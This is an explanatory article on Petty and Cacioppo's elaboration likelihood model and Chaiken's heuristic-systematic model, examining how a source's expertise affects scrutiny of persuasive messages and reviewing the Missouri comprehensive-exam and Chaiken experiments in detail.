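# The elaboration likelihood model: how source expertise and other cues affect scrutiny of a message

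## The question and the basic terms

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion. The social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it in the late 1970s and the 1980s to explain why a message can change minds in one setting and fail in another. According to the model, people weigh a message's arguments closely when they have the motivation and ability to do so. Otherwise they tend to rely on simpler cues, such as how expert the speaker appears to be. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credited this model and the similar heuristic-systematic model of Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their time.

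Suppose a university is considering a rule that final-year students must pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate. One argument for the rule is that a friend of the author had to take such an exam and now holds a prestigious academic post. This is weak support because it concerns one person, and the exam may have had nothing to do with their career. The argument might appear in a report by a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, or in one by a local high school class. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, compared these two sources at the University of Missouri. The source made a clear difference only to students who expected the exam to be introduced long after they had left.

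The professor's name could win a student's agreement directly, without the student examining the story about the friend. It could also change how closely the student examines the story. Some people may examine it less closely because an expert has presumably checked it, while others may examine it more closely because an expert seems worth listening to.

### Attitudes, arguments and cues

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a person's general evaluation of an object, an issue, another person or themselves. Researchers usually measure attitudes with rating scales. The Missouri students, for example, rated comprehensive exams from good to bad and from wise to foolish, and marked their agreement with the proposal on a scale from 1 to 11. Persuasion is any change in an attitude that results from a message.

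An argument is any information in a message that helps a person judge the merits of what the message recommends. A peripheral cue is a feature of the situation that can sway an attitude without any thought about the arguments. Cues can include the speaker's title, a pleasant picture, or the number of reasons given.

The same feature can be an argument for one person and a cue for another. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows two riders in mountain country above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar may read the list for its content. A teenage smoker who wants to look tough may find the relevant information in the picture, because that smoker chooses a brand for its image. For an older non-smoker, who has no decision to make, the scenery may create only a passing liking. A teenage non-smoker may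 be impressed that there are twenty reasons and read none of them. Researchers who call a feature a cue therefore have to show that it works as one for the particular audience.

The two qualities of a source that matter most here are expertise and trustworthiness. Crano and Riffat, in *The Demise of Trust*, follow the definitions that Carl Hovland's research group at Yale University published in 1953. Source expertise is the source's apparent capacity to produce valid information. Source trustworthiness is the degree to which the source seems to want to inform people rather than persuade them for its own gain. Source credibility combines the two. A salesman may know a product thoroughly and still lack credibility because he profits from the sale, and an honest friend who knows nothing about the subject lacks it too.

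### Elaboration and the two routes

Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. Scrutiny is elaboration aimed at finding out whether the arguments are good. The amount of elaboration can range from none to a careful examination of every point. If the Secretary of the Treasury makes a tax proposal, one citizen might go to the library, consult a tax lawyer and rework last year's return under the new rules. Another might accept the proposal because the Secretary presumably knows about taxes, and a third might reject it because it is a tax increase.

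The first citizen takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, on which attitudes change because a person has weighed the arguments. The other two take the peripheral route, on which a person relies on a cue or a simple rule instead. Which route is likelier depends on motivation and ability. A personal stake in the issue, which psychologists call involvement, gives a person more reason to think it through. Ability depends on such things as prior knowledge, the clarity of the message and freedom from distraction. A motivated person who cannot follow the arguments may still have to rely on the source.

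The peripheral route can involve a good deal of mental work. Petty and Cacioppo compare it to a student who has not prepared for a multiple-choice test and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that "c" has come up twice already. This student is thinking about tests in general rather than about the question. In the same way, a listener may notice that a speaker is arguing against his own interests, conclude that he must be honest, and accept his claim. That inference may be sensible, but the listener has not examined the speaker's arguments. Elaboration makes a sound judgement more likely but does not guarantee one, just as a prepared student can still get the answer wrong.

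### The puzzle of the expert source

Hovland's group ran some of the first careful experiments on sources. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course articles on four current controversies and varied the name at the end of each. The same article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which about 1 percent had.

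Across the four topics, a net 23.0 percent of opinions (moves towards the article's position minus moves away from it) shifted towards the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6 percent when it was not. Both groups learned the facts equally well, answering 84.0 and 81.5 percent of the quiz questions correctly, so distrust interfered with acceptance rather than learning. Four weeks later, the trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Net change from the original opinions had fallen to about 12 percent for them and risen to about 14 percent for the distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered some of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source.

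The experiment does not show how the sources' names affected the students' thinking. A reader can learn a fact for a quiz without asking whether it supports the conclusion, so equal learning does not mean equal scrutiny. Oppenheimer and *Pravda* also differed in expertise and trustworthiness, and the design cannot separate their effects. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist, the less trusted source, changed slightly more opinions than *Fortune* magazine did, though with about thirty readers in each group that difference may be due to chance.

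Later studies of expertise produced conflicting results. Among those Petty and Cacioppo cite, Kelman and Hovland (1953) found that an expert source helped persuasion, Rhine and Severance (1970) found no effect, and Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) reported that it could hurt. Researchers could not predict which effect expertise would have. Most other factors they had tried, including features of the message and the audience, had produced similarly inconsistent results. In 1977 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif described a "reigning confusion in the area".

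By then many psychologists had changed their minds about how persuasion works. Early researchers had put much weight on whether people understood and remembered a message. From the late 1960s, Anthony Greenwald and others argued that people's attitudes depend on their own thoughts about the message, such as the objections they raise, the examples they supply and the consequences they imagine. According to this "cognitive response approach", two people can remember the same argument and come away with opposite attitudes. The results of the Missouri experiment fit this view well, since Petty and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many arguments students could recall and how far they agreed (.05 for strong arguments and −.09 for weak ones).

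Petty and Cacioppo came to the puzzle indirectly, by asking why some attitude changes last while others soon fade. They concluded that the many existing theories each described one of two processes, and that both were real. If so, the contradictory findings about experts might come from audiences in different states of mind. To test that idea, researchers needed a way to tell how much an audience was thinking.

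### How researchers detect scrutiny

Researchers can't observe a person weighing an argument, and people may misjudge how carefully they reached an opinion, so the main way to measure scrutiny is indirect. Researchers write two versions of a message that recommend the same thing, one with strong arguments and one with weak arguments, and give each version to different people. People who weigh the arguments should agree more with the strong version, while people who ignore them should agree equally with either. The difference in agreement between those who received the strong version and those who received the weak one is the argument-quality gap, and a large gap indicates scrutiny.

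The researchers first collect a pool of arguments and ask a separate group to think about them. Arguments that draw mostly favourable thoughts count as strong, and arguments that draw mostly objections count as weak. In the exam materials, one strong argument cites a five-year study at Duke University in which grades rose by 31 percent after the exam was introduced, compared with 8 percent at similar universities without it. The weak arguments include the story of the author's friend and the claim that the exam would make students more anxious. Both versions in the Missouri experiment had eight arguments and were the same length. Petty and colleagues kept these equal because Chaiken, in a 1980 experiment, had compared messages with two and with six arguments, and people can notice that a message has many arguments without judging any of them.

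The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that the method is circular. If a strong argument is defined as one that persuades people who think about it, then finding that strong arguments persuade such people is no discovery. He compared it to finding that bachelors are unmarried. The objection holds against anyone who presents the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments as proof that good reasoning persuades. It is less of a problem for using the gap to measure thinking. Once a pretest has established how people respond to the arguments when they think about them, researchers can use the gap to judge whether another audience, facing a different source, is thinking about them too.

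Some independent evidence also suggests that the strong arguments are in fact strong. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), two judges assessed eighteen arguments from the exam materials using a checklist from argumentation theory, with questions such as whether another explanation was plausible. About 25 percent of the answers for the weak arguments were negative, compared with 3 percent for the strong ones.

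The work of Areni and Lutz in 1988 raises a more awkward problem. They divided argument quality into how likely the exam is to have the promised consequence and how desirable that consequence would be. Their participants saw a difference between the strong and weak arguments only in desirability. The two judges in 2002 found weaknesses of both kinds, so ordinary readers had probably missed the flaws in the evidence. Responses to strong and weak arguments can therefore differ because people prefer higher starting salaries to greater anxiety, even if nobody has asked whether the exam would cause either. Such a difference shows that readers took in and evaluated the content, but not that they tested the evidence.

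The second method is thought-listing. After the message, participants write down whatever went through their minds, and judges or the participants themselves sort the entries into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. The number of thoughts about the issue gives an estimate of how much people elaborated, and the balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts gives the direction. This helps when a reader thinks hard but looks only for reasons to approve, and so finds merit even in weak arguments, a case the gap can miss. However, people write the list after they have formed an opinion, so some entries may be justifications they invented on the spot. Researchers can therefore be more confident when the list and the gap agree.

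### How to read an interaction

Most of the evidence on sources consists of interactions, statistical results in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here the two factors are the source and the quality of the arguments. The invented figures below give average agreement with the exam proposal on a scale from 1 to 11. The first row is the comparison group, and the other three show different ways an expert's name might affect agreement.

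| Source of the report | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school class | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Expert, if the name acts only as a cue | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Expert, if the name lowers scrutiny | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Expert, if the name raises scrutiny | 8 | 3 | 5 |

If the name acts only as a cue, it adds two points to both versions, so the gap stays at 2 and there is no interaction. If the name lowers scrutiny, readers take the expert's word whatever the report contains. The weak version then gains three points and the strong version gains one, so the gap disappears. If the name raises scrutiny, the strong version gains two points, and the weak version loses one because readers notice its poor arguments.

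Averaging across the strong and weak reports would hide much of this. The expert's average is 7, against 5 for the high-school class, both when the name is only a cue and when it lowers scrutiny, so a researcher who ignored argument quality would report the same two-point advantage in either case. If the name made readers more attentive, a researcher who used only the weak report would conclude that expertise makes a message less persuasive, while one who used only the strong report would conclude that it helps. Studies in the 1970s could have contradicted one another in this way without any of them being wrong.

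To test for an interaction, researchers subtract one gap from the other and ask whether chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. In the last row the difference is 5 minus 2, or 3 points. Such tests need many participants because the result includes sampling error from four groups, two for each gap. The Missouri experiment had 145 students in eight conditions, or about eighteen in each.

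## What the theory says a source can do

Attributing a message to an expert can widen, close or leave unchanged the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, and the elaboration likelihood model allows for all three results. That is useful only if researchers can predict which one will occur. Petty and Cacioppo tried to make this possible in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, which sets out the theory as seven postulates.

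### The seven postulates

1. People want to hold correct attitudes. "Correct" here means correct by the person's own standards. One such standard is whether other people agree.
2. How much people think about a message, and in what way, varies with the person and the situation.
3. A feature of the situation can change attitudes by serving as an argument, by serving as a peripheral cue, or by affecting how much people think and in which direction.
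4. Some features raise or lower scrutiny in a relatively objective way. More scrutiny makes the merits of good arguments and the flaws of bad ones easier to see, and less scrutiny makes both harder to see.
5. Other features bias people's thinking, so that favourable thoughts (or unfavourable ones) come more easily than the arguments warrant.
6. When people are less willing or able to weigh arguments, cues have relatively more influence on their attitudes. When scrutiny rises, cues have relatively less.
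7. Attitude changes that come mostly from weighing arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to opposing messages than changes that come mostly from cues.

People who want correct opinions can still have good reason not to examine most messages. Petty and Cacioppo cite Miller and colleagues, who pointed out in 1975 that a person who scrutinised every message of the day would have no attention left for anything else. People therefore have to choose which messages to examine, and Petty and Cacioppo assume that they put in more effort when being right matters more to them.

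Two of their examples show the difference between objective and biased thinking. A couple looking for their first mortgage want the best loan and don't much mind which bank offers it, so they will probably compare the offers fairly. Parents who have to decide whether their children are delinquents may think hard too, but they would much rather reach one answer than the other. Purely objective or purely biased thinking is probably rare, since most people have mixed motives and know more about one side of an issue than the other.

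### The continuum and the trade-off

Elaboration is a matter of degree, so the peripheral and central routes are the low and high ends of a scale. Much ordinary persuasion falls between them.

Petty and Cacioppo arranged the older theories of persuasion along the same scale. Theories of conditioning, in which people come to like something because it keeps appearing with something pleasant, are near the bottom. Theories in which people apply a simple rule are also towards the low end, and trust in experts usually works this way. Theories such as the cognitive response approach are at the top. Petty and Cacioppo suspected that children move up the scale as they grow. A small child goes by what feels good, and an older one by rules such as "my mother knows what's right". Adults can weigh arguments on subjects they care about and know something about, but they still use simple rules on other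 subjects.

The sixth postulate applies to every level of scrutiny. Among students who will never sit the comprehensive exam, the Princeton professor's name should have a large effect on agreement and the quality of the arguments a small one, with the reverse among students who will have to sit it. The word "relatively" in the postulate allows a cue to keep some influence even on careful readers.

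A motivated student who relies on the professor's name only because the statistics are too hard may later learn enough to reconsider the question. The student may then start from whatever they still remember. People may better remember the arguments for their own side or the weaker arguments for the other side, which would bias their later thinking.

### Five roles for an expert's name

When people think little about a message, the professor's name can serve as a cue, which doesn't change the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments. That gap should also be small, since these readers pay little attention to the arguments.

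When people think a lot about a message, an expert's name can be evidence. If the proposal is that this professor will write and mark the exam, her expertise is a reason to expect a good exam. As with the cigarette advertisement, what counts as evidence depends on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo describe work by Snyder and DeBono (1985), who showed people advertisements for products such as a mint-flavoured coffee. Some advertisements promised a cosy evening and others described the flavours. People who were very concerned with the impression they make would pay more for products sold by image, while people less concerned with this would pay more for products sold by their qualities. In Petty and Cacioppo's view, both groups weighed the merits, each by its own standard. An expert's name that works as evidence should raise agreement with both the strong and the weak version. The gap between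 the two should be large, because these readers are also weighing the other arguments.

A source's name can also bias careful thinking. A reader who expects a professor to be right may accept an unclear statistic as sound and think of further reasons why it makes sense. This bias should be greatest when the arguments are ambiguous and smaller when they are clearly strong or clearly weak, so a clearly strong version of a message should still persuade much more than a clearly weak one.

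A source's name can change how much people think about a message, but Petty and Cacioppo's followers expect this only when nothing else has settled the amount of thinking, for example when readers have time but are unsure whether the exam will affect them. A student determined to read every line of a report will do so whoever wrote it, and one who is also trying to follow a noisy conversation cannot read it properly in any case. Experiments have found that when the name does change the amount of thinking, the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments can either widen or narrow.

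In the early 2000s Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala added a role that was not in the 1986 list. They proposed that a source can affect how confident people are in their own thoughts about a message. A student who found a report convincing may trust that reaction more on learning that the author is an expert. A student who found it poor may become surer of the objections, because even an expert could offer nothing better. This information can therefore make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, without any further thinking about the message. The effect is most likely when readers learn about the source after reading the message, because they have already formed thoughts about it.

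| Role of the expert's name | Conditions | Argument-quality gap | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Little thinking | Small, and the name does not change it | Agreement rises but thoughts about the issue do not change |
| Evidence | Much thinking, and expertise bears on the merits | Large, and the name changes it little | Readers give the expertise as a reason |
| Bias | Much thinking, and the arguments are open to interpretation | Large between clearly strong and clearly weak versions | Thoughts become more favourable, most of all for mixed arguments |
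| Amount of thinking | Nothing else has made thinking high or low | Widens or narrows | Readers have more or fewer thoughts about the arguments |
| Confidence in thoughts | Much thinking, and readers usually learn of the source afterwards | Widens | Readers have the same thoughts but trust them more |

Researchers therefore cannot identify the source's role from the gap alone. The source can leave the gap unchanged whether it serves as a cue or as evidence, and only the gap's overall size hints at which. A wider gap may mean that the source's name made people read more closely, or that it made them more confident in what they had already thought. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers have to examine the thoughts that participants list and ask how confident participants are in those thoughts.

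### Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguished accepting a message's arguments from accepting its conclusion, which earlier researchers had tended to treat as the same thing. In systematic processing, people accept the conclusion because they have understood and evaluated the arguments. In heuristic processing, they judge the conclusion without evaluating the arguments, using a rule learned from experience, such as that what experts say is usually true. The rule saves effort, but people who rely on it too much will sometimes accept or reject a conclusion they would have judged differently after a closer look.

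The first experiment, with 207 students at the University of Massachusetts, used likability rather than expertise. An administrator praised or insulted undergraduates in an interview and then gave either two or six arguments, for example for sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and his likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss another topic changed their opinions more when he was likable, and the number of arguments made no difference. Petty and Cacioppo later included this trade-off between arguments and cues in their sixth postulate.

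Chaiken's model also explains when people stop thinking, using two principles that Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*. The least effort principle is that people prefer the easier kind of processing, other things being equal. The sufficiency principle is that they keep going until they are as confident in their judgement as they want to be. The difference between their actual and desired confidence is the confidence gap. People stop if a rule of thumb closes this gap, and otherwise turn to the arguments if they are able to.

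Suppose, using invented figures, that a student wants to be 70 percent sure about the exam proposal. The professor's name alone makes the student 75 percent sure, so the student reads no further. A high-school class's name makes the student only 40 percent sure, so the student starts reading the arguments. Now suppose the exam will count towards the student's own degree, and the student wants to be 90 percent sure. The professor's name is no longer enough, so the student reads the report whichever source is named.

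According to the sufficiency principle, an expert source should often reduce scrutiny because the name gives readers confidence that they would otherwise have to get from the arguments. The principle also suggests that readers who find an expert's arguments poor may lose that confidence and examine the message more closely. Maheswaran and Chaiken tested this in 1991 by giving people messages whose content either matched or contradicted a cue. People with an important task thought carefully about both kinds of message. People with an unimportant task thought carefully only when the content contradicted the cue, and otherwise relied mainly on the cue. They could hardly have noticed the contradiction without taking in some of the content, so even uninterested readers seem to pay some attention to what a message contains.

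### How the two kinds of processing combine

In Chaiken's model, people can use a rule of thumb and weigh the arguments at the same time. If both point the same way, their effects can add up. If the arguments contradict the rule, weighing them can weaken or cancel the rule's effect. If the arguments are unclear, the rule can bias how people interpret them.

An experiment that Chaiken and Maheswaran published in 1994 produced all three patterns. They asked people about a new telephone answering machine called the XT-100. Some participants learned that they were in a small group whose opinions would matter a lot, and that the machine would go on sale in their area. Others learned that they were in a large group, that individual opinions did not matter and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere. Everyone read a favourable description, which came either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine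 that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. The description contained strong arguments, weak arguments or an ambiguous mixture.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood report that participants whose opinions did not matter liked the machine better when the description came from the magazine, whatever the description said. Those whose opinions mattered responded to the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak. The source had no effect on them when the magazine gave weak arguments or Kmart gave strong ones, but when the source and the arguments agreed, the source had its own influence in addition to that of the arguments. When the description was ambiguous, these careful readers had more favourable thoughts about the machine if the description came from the magazine and less favourable ones if it came from Kmart, and the source also had some direct effect.

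"Direct" here means that the thoughts people listed did not account for the effect. Participants who had sensible reasons for trusting the magazine but did not write them down would look as if they had followed a rule without thinking. The two sources also differed in trustworthiness, not only expertise, because Kmart had something to sell. The experiment is good evidence that a source can bias careful thinking, but weaker evidence that people also use an unexamined rule.

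Careful people may also examine the rule itself. In 1998 Darke and colleagues told students either that 80 percent of their fellow students supported comprehensive exams or that 80 percent opposed them, and gave no arguments. The figure came from a poll of either ten students or a thousand. Students who would not be affected went along with the poll whatever its size. Students who might have to sit the exams gave more weight to the large poll, and their own thoughts leaned the same way as the poll. People might judge experts in a similar way. An interested reader could check whether a professor's field is relevant to the topic, instead of relying on the title as an uninterested reader would.

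Chaiken and her colleagues later added that people sometimes want to protect an opinion they already hold, or to get along with others, rather than find the truth. People who are defending an opinion may apply the rule that experts know best when the expert agrees with them, and the rule that outsiders can't be trusted when the expert disagrees. They usually believe they are being fair. So the effect of a source's expertise can depend on what the expert says as well as on how hard people are thinking. Petty and Cacioppo's fifth postulate also covers biased thinking, but it does not distinguish between these motives.

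### Where the two models differ

Chaiken and Ledgerwood say a main difference between the elaboration likelihood model and their own is that the former treats the two routes as mutually exclusive, while theirs allows both to operate at once. This is hard to reconcile with the 1986 text, in which Petty and Cacioppo described a continuum and wrote of attitude changes that result "mostly" from arguments or "mostly" from cues. They later denied that their theory rules out the use of both together. The models differ in emphasis. Petty and Cacioppo stressed that cues lose influence as thinking increases, whereas Chaiken stressed that a cue may still add to the effect of the arguments.

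A clearer difference is that heuristic processing requires a rule that the person has learned, can recall and considers reliable, whereas the peripheral route also includes conditioning, which may involve no rule. The seven postulates also contain no counterpart to the sufficiency principle. Petty and Cacioppo list conditions that make people think more or less, while Chaiken's model links such conditions to how confident people are and how confident they want to be. That link makes it possible to guess whether a source's expertise will increase or reduce scrutiny.

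### What each route leaves behind

Two students may read the same report and end up equally in favour of the exam, one because of the evidence and the other because of the professor's name. Petty and Cacioppo predict that the first student's attitude will last longer, better resist arguments against the exam, and have more influence on behaviour, such as how the student votes in a campus ballot.

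*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* gives several reasons why attitudes are stronger when people form them by weighing arguments. Students who weigh the arguments about the exam have to compare each one with what they already know. This repeated thinking strengthens the connections between their beliefs about the exam and makes the attitude easier to bring to mind. Students who rely on the professor's name may need to think about the exam only once. Those who have worked through the evidence can use it to answer an opponent. They may also be more confident in their opinion because they notice that they have thought hard about the question.

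To test whether the opinion changes lasted, Chaiken telephoned the students about ten days later under the pretext of a campus opinion survey. As predicted, changes that came from the arguments lasted better than those that came from liking the administrator. The earlier Yale experiment is consistent with this, since the trusted sources lost their advantage after four weeks, but nobody measured which route those students had taken.

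The prediction applies to two people whose attitudes have changed equally after the same message. An attitude that began with a cue may still become just as durable if the cue is repeated enough, which is one reason advertisers and political campaigns keep repeating theirs. Someone who buys a product or votes for a candidate because of a cue may also start paying attention to the arguments afterwards, because the matter now concerns them.

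An attitude's durability is also no evidence that it is sound. If an expert's name biases a careful reader in favour of a message, the resulting attitude rests on many thoughts about the issue and should last like any other attitude formed through the central route. The name may therefore have a more lasting influence on this reader than on one who merely takes the expert's word.

### Can any result count against the theory?

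Because the theory gives a source so many roles, it can explain opposite results. If an expert makes a message more persuasive, the expert's name may have been a cue or a piece of evidence. If the expert makes it less persuasive, the name may have drawn attention to weak arguments or made readers surer of their objections. If the expert makes no difference, readers may have been focused on the arguments. Simply Psychology's teaching page *Elaboration Likelihood Model* includes the common complaint that the model is so flexible that it is hard to prove wrong. Kitchen and colleagues (2014), in *The elaboration likelihood model*, count the model's descriptive nature and the continuum among its disputed points. A theory can describe many kinds of persuasion accurately without being much help in predicting new cases.

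Petty and Cacioppo reply that researchers can specify when a variable will take on each role, and that the most important condition is the level of elaboration, or how much people think about the message. When they think little, an expert's name should act as a cue. When they think a lot, it should serve as evidence, bias their thoughts, or affect their confidence in those thoughts. It should change how much they think only when elaboration is moderate.

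This does rule out some results. It would be evidence against the sixth postulate if students who had to sit the exam read the report in a quiet room with plenty of time, and the professor's name swayed them strongly while the quality of the arguments made no difference. The Missouri experiment could have produced this result but did not. The reply also rules out an expert's name widening the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments among people too distracted to follow them.

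The theory is harder to test in experiments with only one level of involvement. Nobody has put numbers on the elaboration continuum, so there is no agreed point at which low elaboration becomes moderate. If an expert's name widens the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments in a supposedly low-elaboration group, a defender can say that the group was thinking a moderate amount. This reasoning is circular if researchers judge the level of elaboration from the same gap they are trying to explain. They can avoid the problem by fixing several levels in advance, checking them with a separate measure and predicting how the effect of the name will change from one level to the next.

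When elaboration is high, researchers can't tell from that alone which role a source plays, because three are possible. They also need to know whether the source's expertise bears on the merits, whether the arguments are ambiguous and when readers learned about the source. An experimenter can control all three conditions, but a critic of an ordinary news article or sales pitch usually can't. Another question is why expertise should be evidence only for people who think hard. Kruglanski and Thompson and proponents of Bayesian models treat it as evidence at every level of elaboration, which would make the separate role of cue unnecessary.

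The reply is weakest on whether an expert's name makes people check a message more or less. The fourth postulate allows either, even when elaboration is known to be moderate. Chaiken's sufficiency principle suggests less checking, since the name adds to the reader's confidence. However, a reader who expects to learn something from an expert may think the report is more worth the effort than one by a high-school class. To make a firm prediction, a researcher has to add an assumption about what readers hope to get from the message before seeing the results.

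## Experiments that vary expertise, arguments and involvement together

The elaboration likelihood model makes its firmest predictions about the two ends of the elaboration scale. People with a personal stake in an issue should respond mainly to the arguments, and people without one should respond more to the source. Researchers have to vary the source, the arguments and the stake to test both predictions in one study.

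Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) explain in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* why involvement is the hardest of the three to vary cleanly. Some researchers had compared people who already cared about an issue with people who did not, but such groups also tend to differ in how much they know and how extreme their opinions are. Others, including Rhine and Severance (1970), had compared a topic that mattered to people with one that did not, so other differences between the topics could have affected their results. Apsler and Sears (1968) used a better method. They gave all the students the same proposal to change university rules, but randomly chose which students were told it would take effect while they were still enrolled and which were told it would take effect after they had graduated.

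### The Missouri exam experiment

As a cover story, Petty and colleagues told the 145 students in the Missouri experiment that the university's new chancellor had asked various people and groups for policy proposals, that a campus radio station might broadcast taped versions, and that the psychology department was helping to rate the tapes for broadcast quality. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and listened over headphones to the case for a compulsory comprehensive exam. The same man read every version of the message.

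Half of the students had read that the chancellor wanted the changes to take effect the following year, so they might have to take the exam themselves, and the other half that the changes would take effect in ten years. Half were told that the tape drew on a report by the Princeton professor's group, the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, and half that the report was by the high-school class. Half heard the strong arguments and half the weak ones, which made eight groups.

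The students then gave their opinion of the exam, supposedly because it might affect their ratings of the tape. The table shows the average attitude in each group. Zero is the average for everyone in the study, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ.

| Source and arguments | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.40 |
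| Commission, weak arguments | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| High-school class, strong arguments | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| High-school class, weak arguments | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Averaging the strong and weak versions for each source shows the effect of the source. Among students who might have to sit the exam, the average is 0.13 for the commission and about 0.02 for the high-school class, a gap of about 0.12 before rounding. Among students who would have left long before the exam, the averages are 0.33 and −0.38, a gap of about 0.71.

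Averaged over the two sources, the scores of students with a stake in the exam were 0.63 after strong arguments and −0.48 after weak ones, a gap of about 1.11. Students without a stake averaged 0.14 and −0.20, a gap of about 0.34. So having a stake made the source matter less and the arguments matter more, as the model predicts.

The statistical support for this is modest. Researchers test an interaction with an F statistic, which compares the size of the effect with the variation among people in the same group. With this many students, F has to exceed about 3.91 to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. F was 3.92 for the interaction between involvement and expertise, so a few different answers could have put it below the threshold. F was 6.05 for the interaction between involvement and argument quality, which is further above the threshold but still not large.

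In comparisons between individual groups, students without a stake agreed reliably more with the commission than with the high-school class only when the arguments were weak (0.25 against −0.64). When the arguments were strong, the difference (0.40 against −0.12) could have been due to chance.

Among these students, the argument-quality gap was 0.15 when the report came from the commission and 0.52 when it came from the class, which hints that the commission's name reduced scrutiny. However, chance could easily produce a difference of that size in groups of about eighteen, and Petty and colleagues found no significant interaction between source and arguments. The results are consistent with an expert's name acting only as a cue, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on scrutiny.

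About two years later, at the request of the journal's reviewers, the researchers asked 18 more students for their opinion of the exam without giving them any message. These students averaged −0.18. Only two of the original groups were reliably more favourable, both made up of students with a stake in the exam who had heard strong arguments. Among students without a stake, the commission's name did not reliably raise agreement above this baseline. Part of its advantage over the high-school class may have come from students who rejected the class's report, since those who heard the class's weak arguments ended up below the baseline. The comparison group of 18 is too small to show how much of the advantage came from this.

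The researchers also checked whether students had noticed the differences between versions. On a scale from 1 to 11, students rated the author's qualifications 6.8 when the source was the commission and 5.7 when it was the high-school class, a surprisingly small difference. The arguments affected this rating more than the source did. It was 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, and critics later based a different interpretation of the experiment on these figures. Because students saw a large difference between the two sets of arguments but not between the two sources, it is unsafe to conclude that arguments are more powerful than sources, and the informative result is how each effect changed with involvement.

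On average, students recalled 4.2 of the strong arguments and 3.2 of the weak ones, and neither involvement nor the source affected recall. If involvement made students think harder, the extra effort must have gone into judging the arguments rather than memorising them.

### Chaiken's two experiments

A year earlier, Chaiken had published the Massachusetts experiment in which a likable or unlikable administrator gave two or six arguments. She defined involvement slightly differently, by whether students expected to discuss the message's topic at a later session.

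The analysis covered 183 students, after excluding some who had become suspicious and others. On a 15-point opinion scale, six arguments changed involved students' opinions by about 1.7 points more than two arguments did, compared with about 0.8 points among uninvolved students. The likable administrator's advantage was 0.6 points among involved students and 1.4 among uninvolved ones.

This is the same trade-off as in Missouri, but the evidence for it is weaker. Chaiken tested each effect within each group, and an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if involvement changes nothing. The direct tests of whether the effects differed between groups gave p-values of .24 and .25, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in four.

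Other measures supported the idea more strongly. The experimenter secretly timed the students, and the involved ones spent longer reading. They also recalled more arguments, an average of 2.40 compared with 1.98. Involvement had no such effect on memory in Missouri, perhaps because those students listened to a tape at a fixed speed, while Chaiken's students could slow down or reread.

The experiment was designed to vary likability, but it also bears on expertise. Students who saw the administrator praise undergraduates rated him as more expert and trustworthy as well as more likable. Students who rated him as more expert tended to change their opinions more (a correlation of .29 among uninvolved students and .25 among involved ones), whereas ratings of his warmth and friendliness had little relation to opinion change. Chaiken concluded that if uninvolved students were using a simple rule,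 it was probably one about expertise. The causation could also run the other way, because people who have come to agree with a speaker may decide that he knows what he is talking about.

The telephone survey about ten days later tested whether the changes would last. Chaiken converted the answers to the original 15-point scale.

| Students | Administrator | Change at first | Change ten days later |
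|---|---|---|---|
| Involved | Likable | 2.48 | 2.78 |
| Involved | Unlikable | 1.88 | 1.54 |
| Uninvolved | Likable | 2.59 | 1.65 |
| Uninvolved | Unlikable | 1.18 | 1.00 |

Opinion change fell significantly only among uninvolved students who had read the likable administrator's interview. They had at first changed their minds as much as involved students, but later lost more than a third of that change. Uninvolved students who read the unlikable administrator's interview had changed their minds little at first, so they had little change to lose.

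Among uninvolved students who got the message from the likable administrator, opinion change faded more in those given two arguments (from 1.98 to 0.70) than in those given six (from 3.16 to 2.53). The groups had only 20 to 26 people each, but the arguments seem to have had some lasting effect even on students who supposedly relied on the speaker.

In a second experiment, 80 students at the University of Toronto read either one argument from a likable administrator or five from an unlikable one, all for a three-term academic year. Students who thought the change was four years further off moved 4.68 points after one argument from the likable administrator and 2.18 after five from the unlikable one. Students who expected it sooner showed the opposite pattern, moving 2.78 and 3.73 points, although that difference was not significant on its own. This time the interaction with involvement passed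 the usual threshold for significance (F = 4.30). Because the administrator and the number of arguments always changed together, their separate effects cannot be determined.

Petty and colleagues had a more basic objection to the experiment that compared two arguments with six. Involved students might have used the number of arguments as a cue, and uninvolved students the speaker's manner, without either group weighing the arguments themselves.

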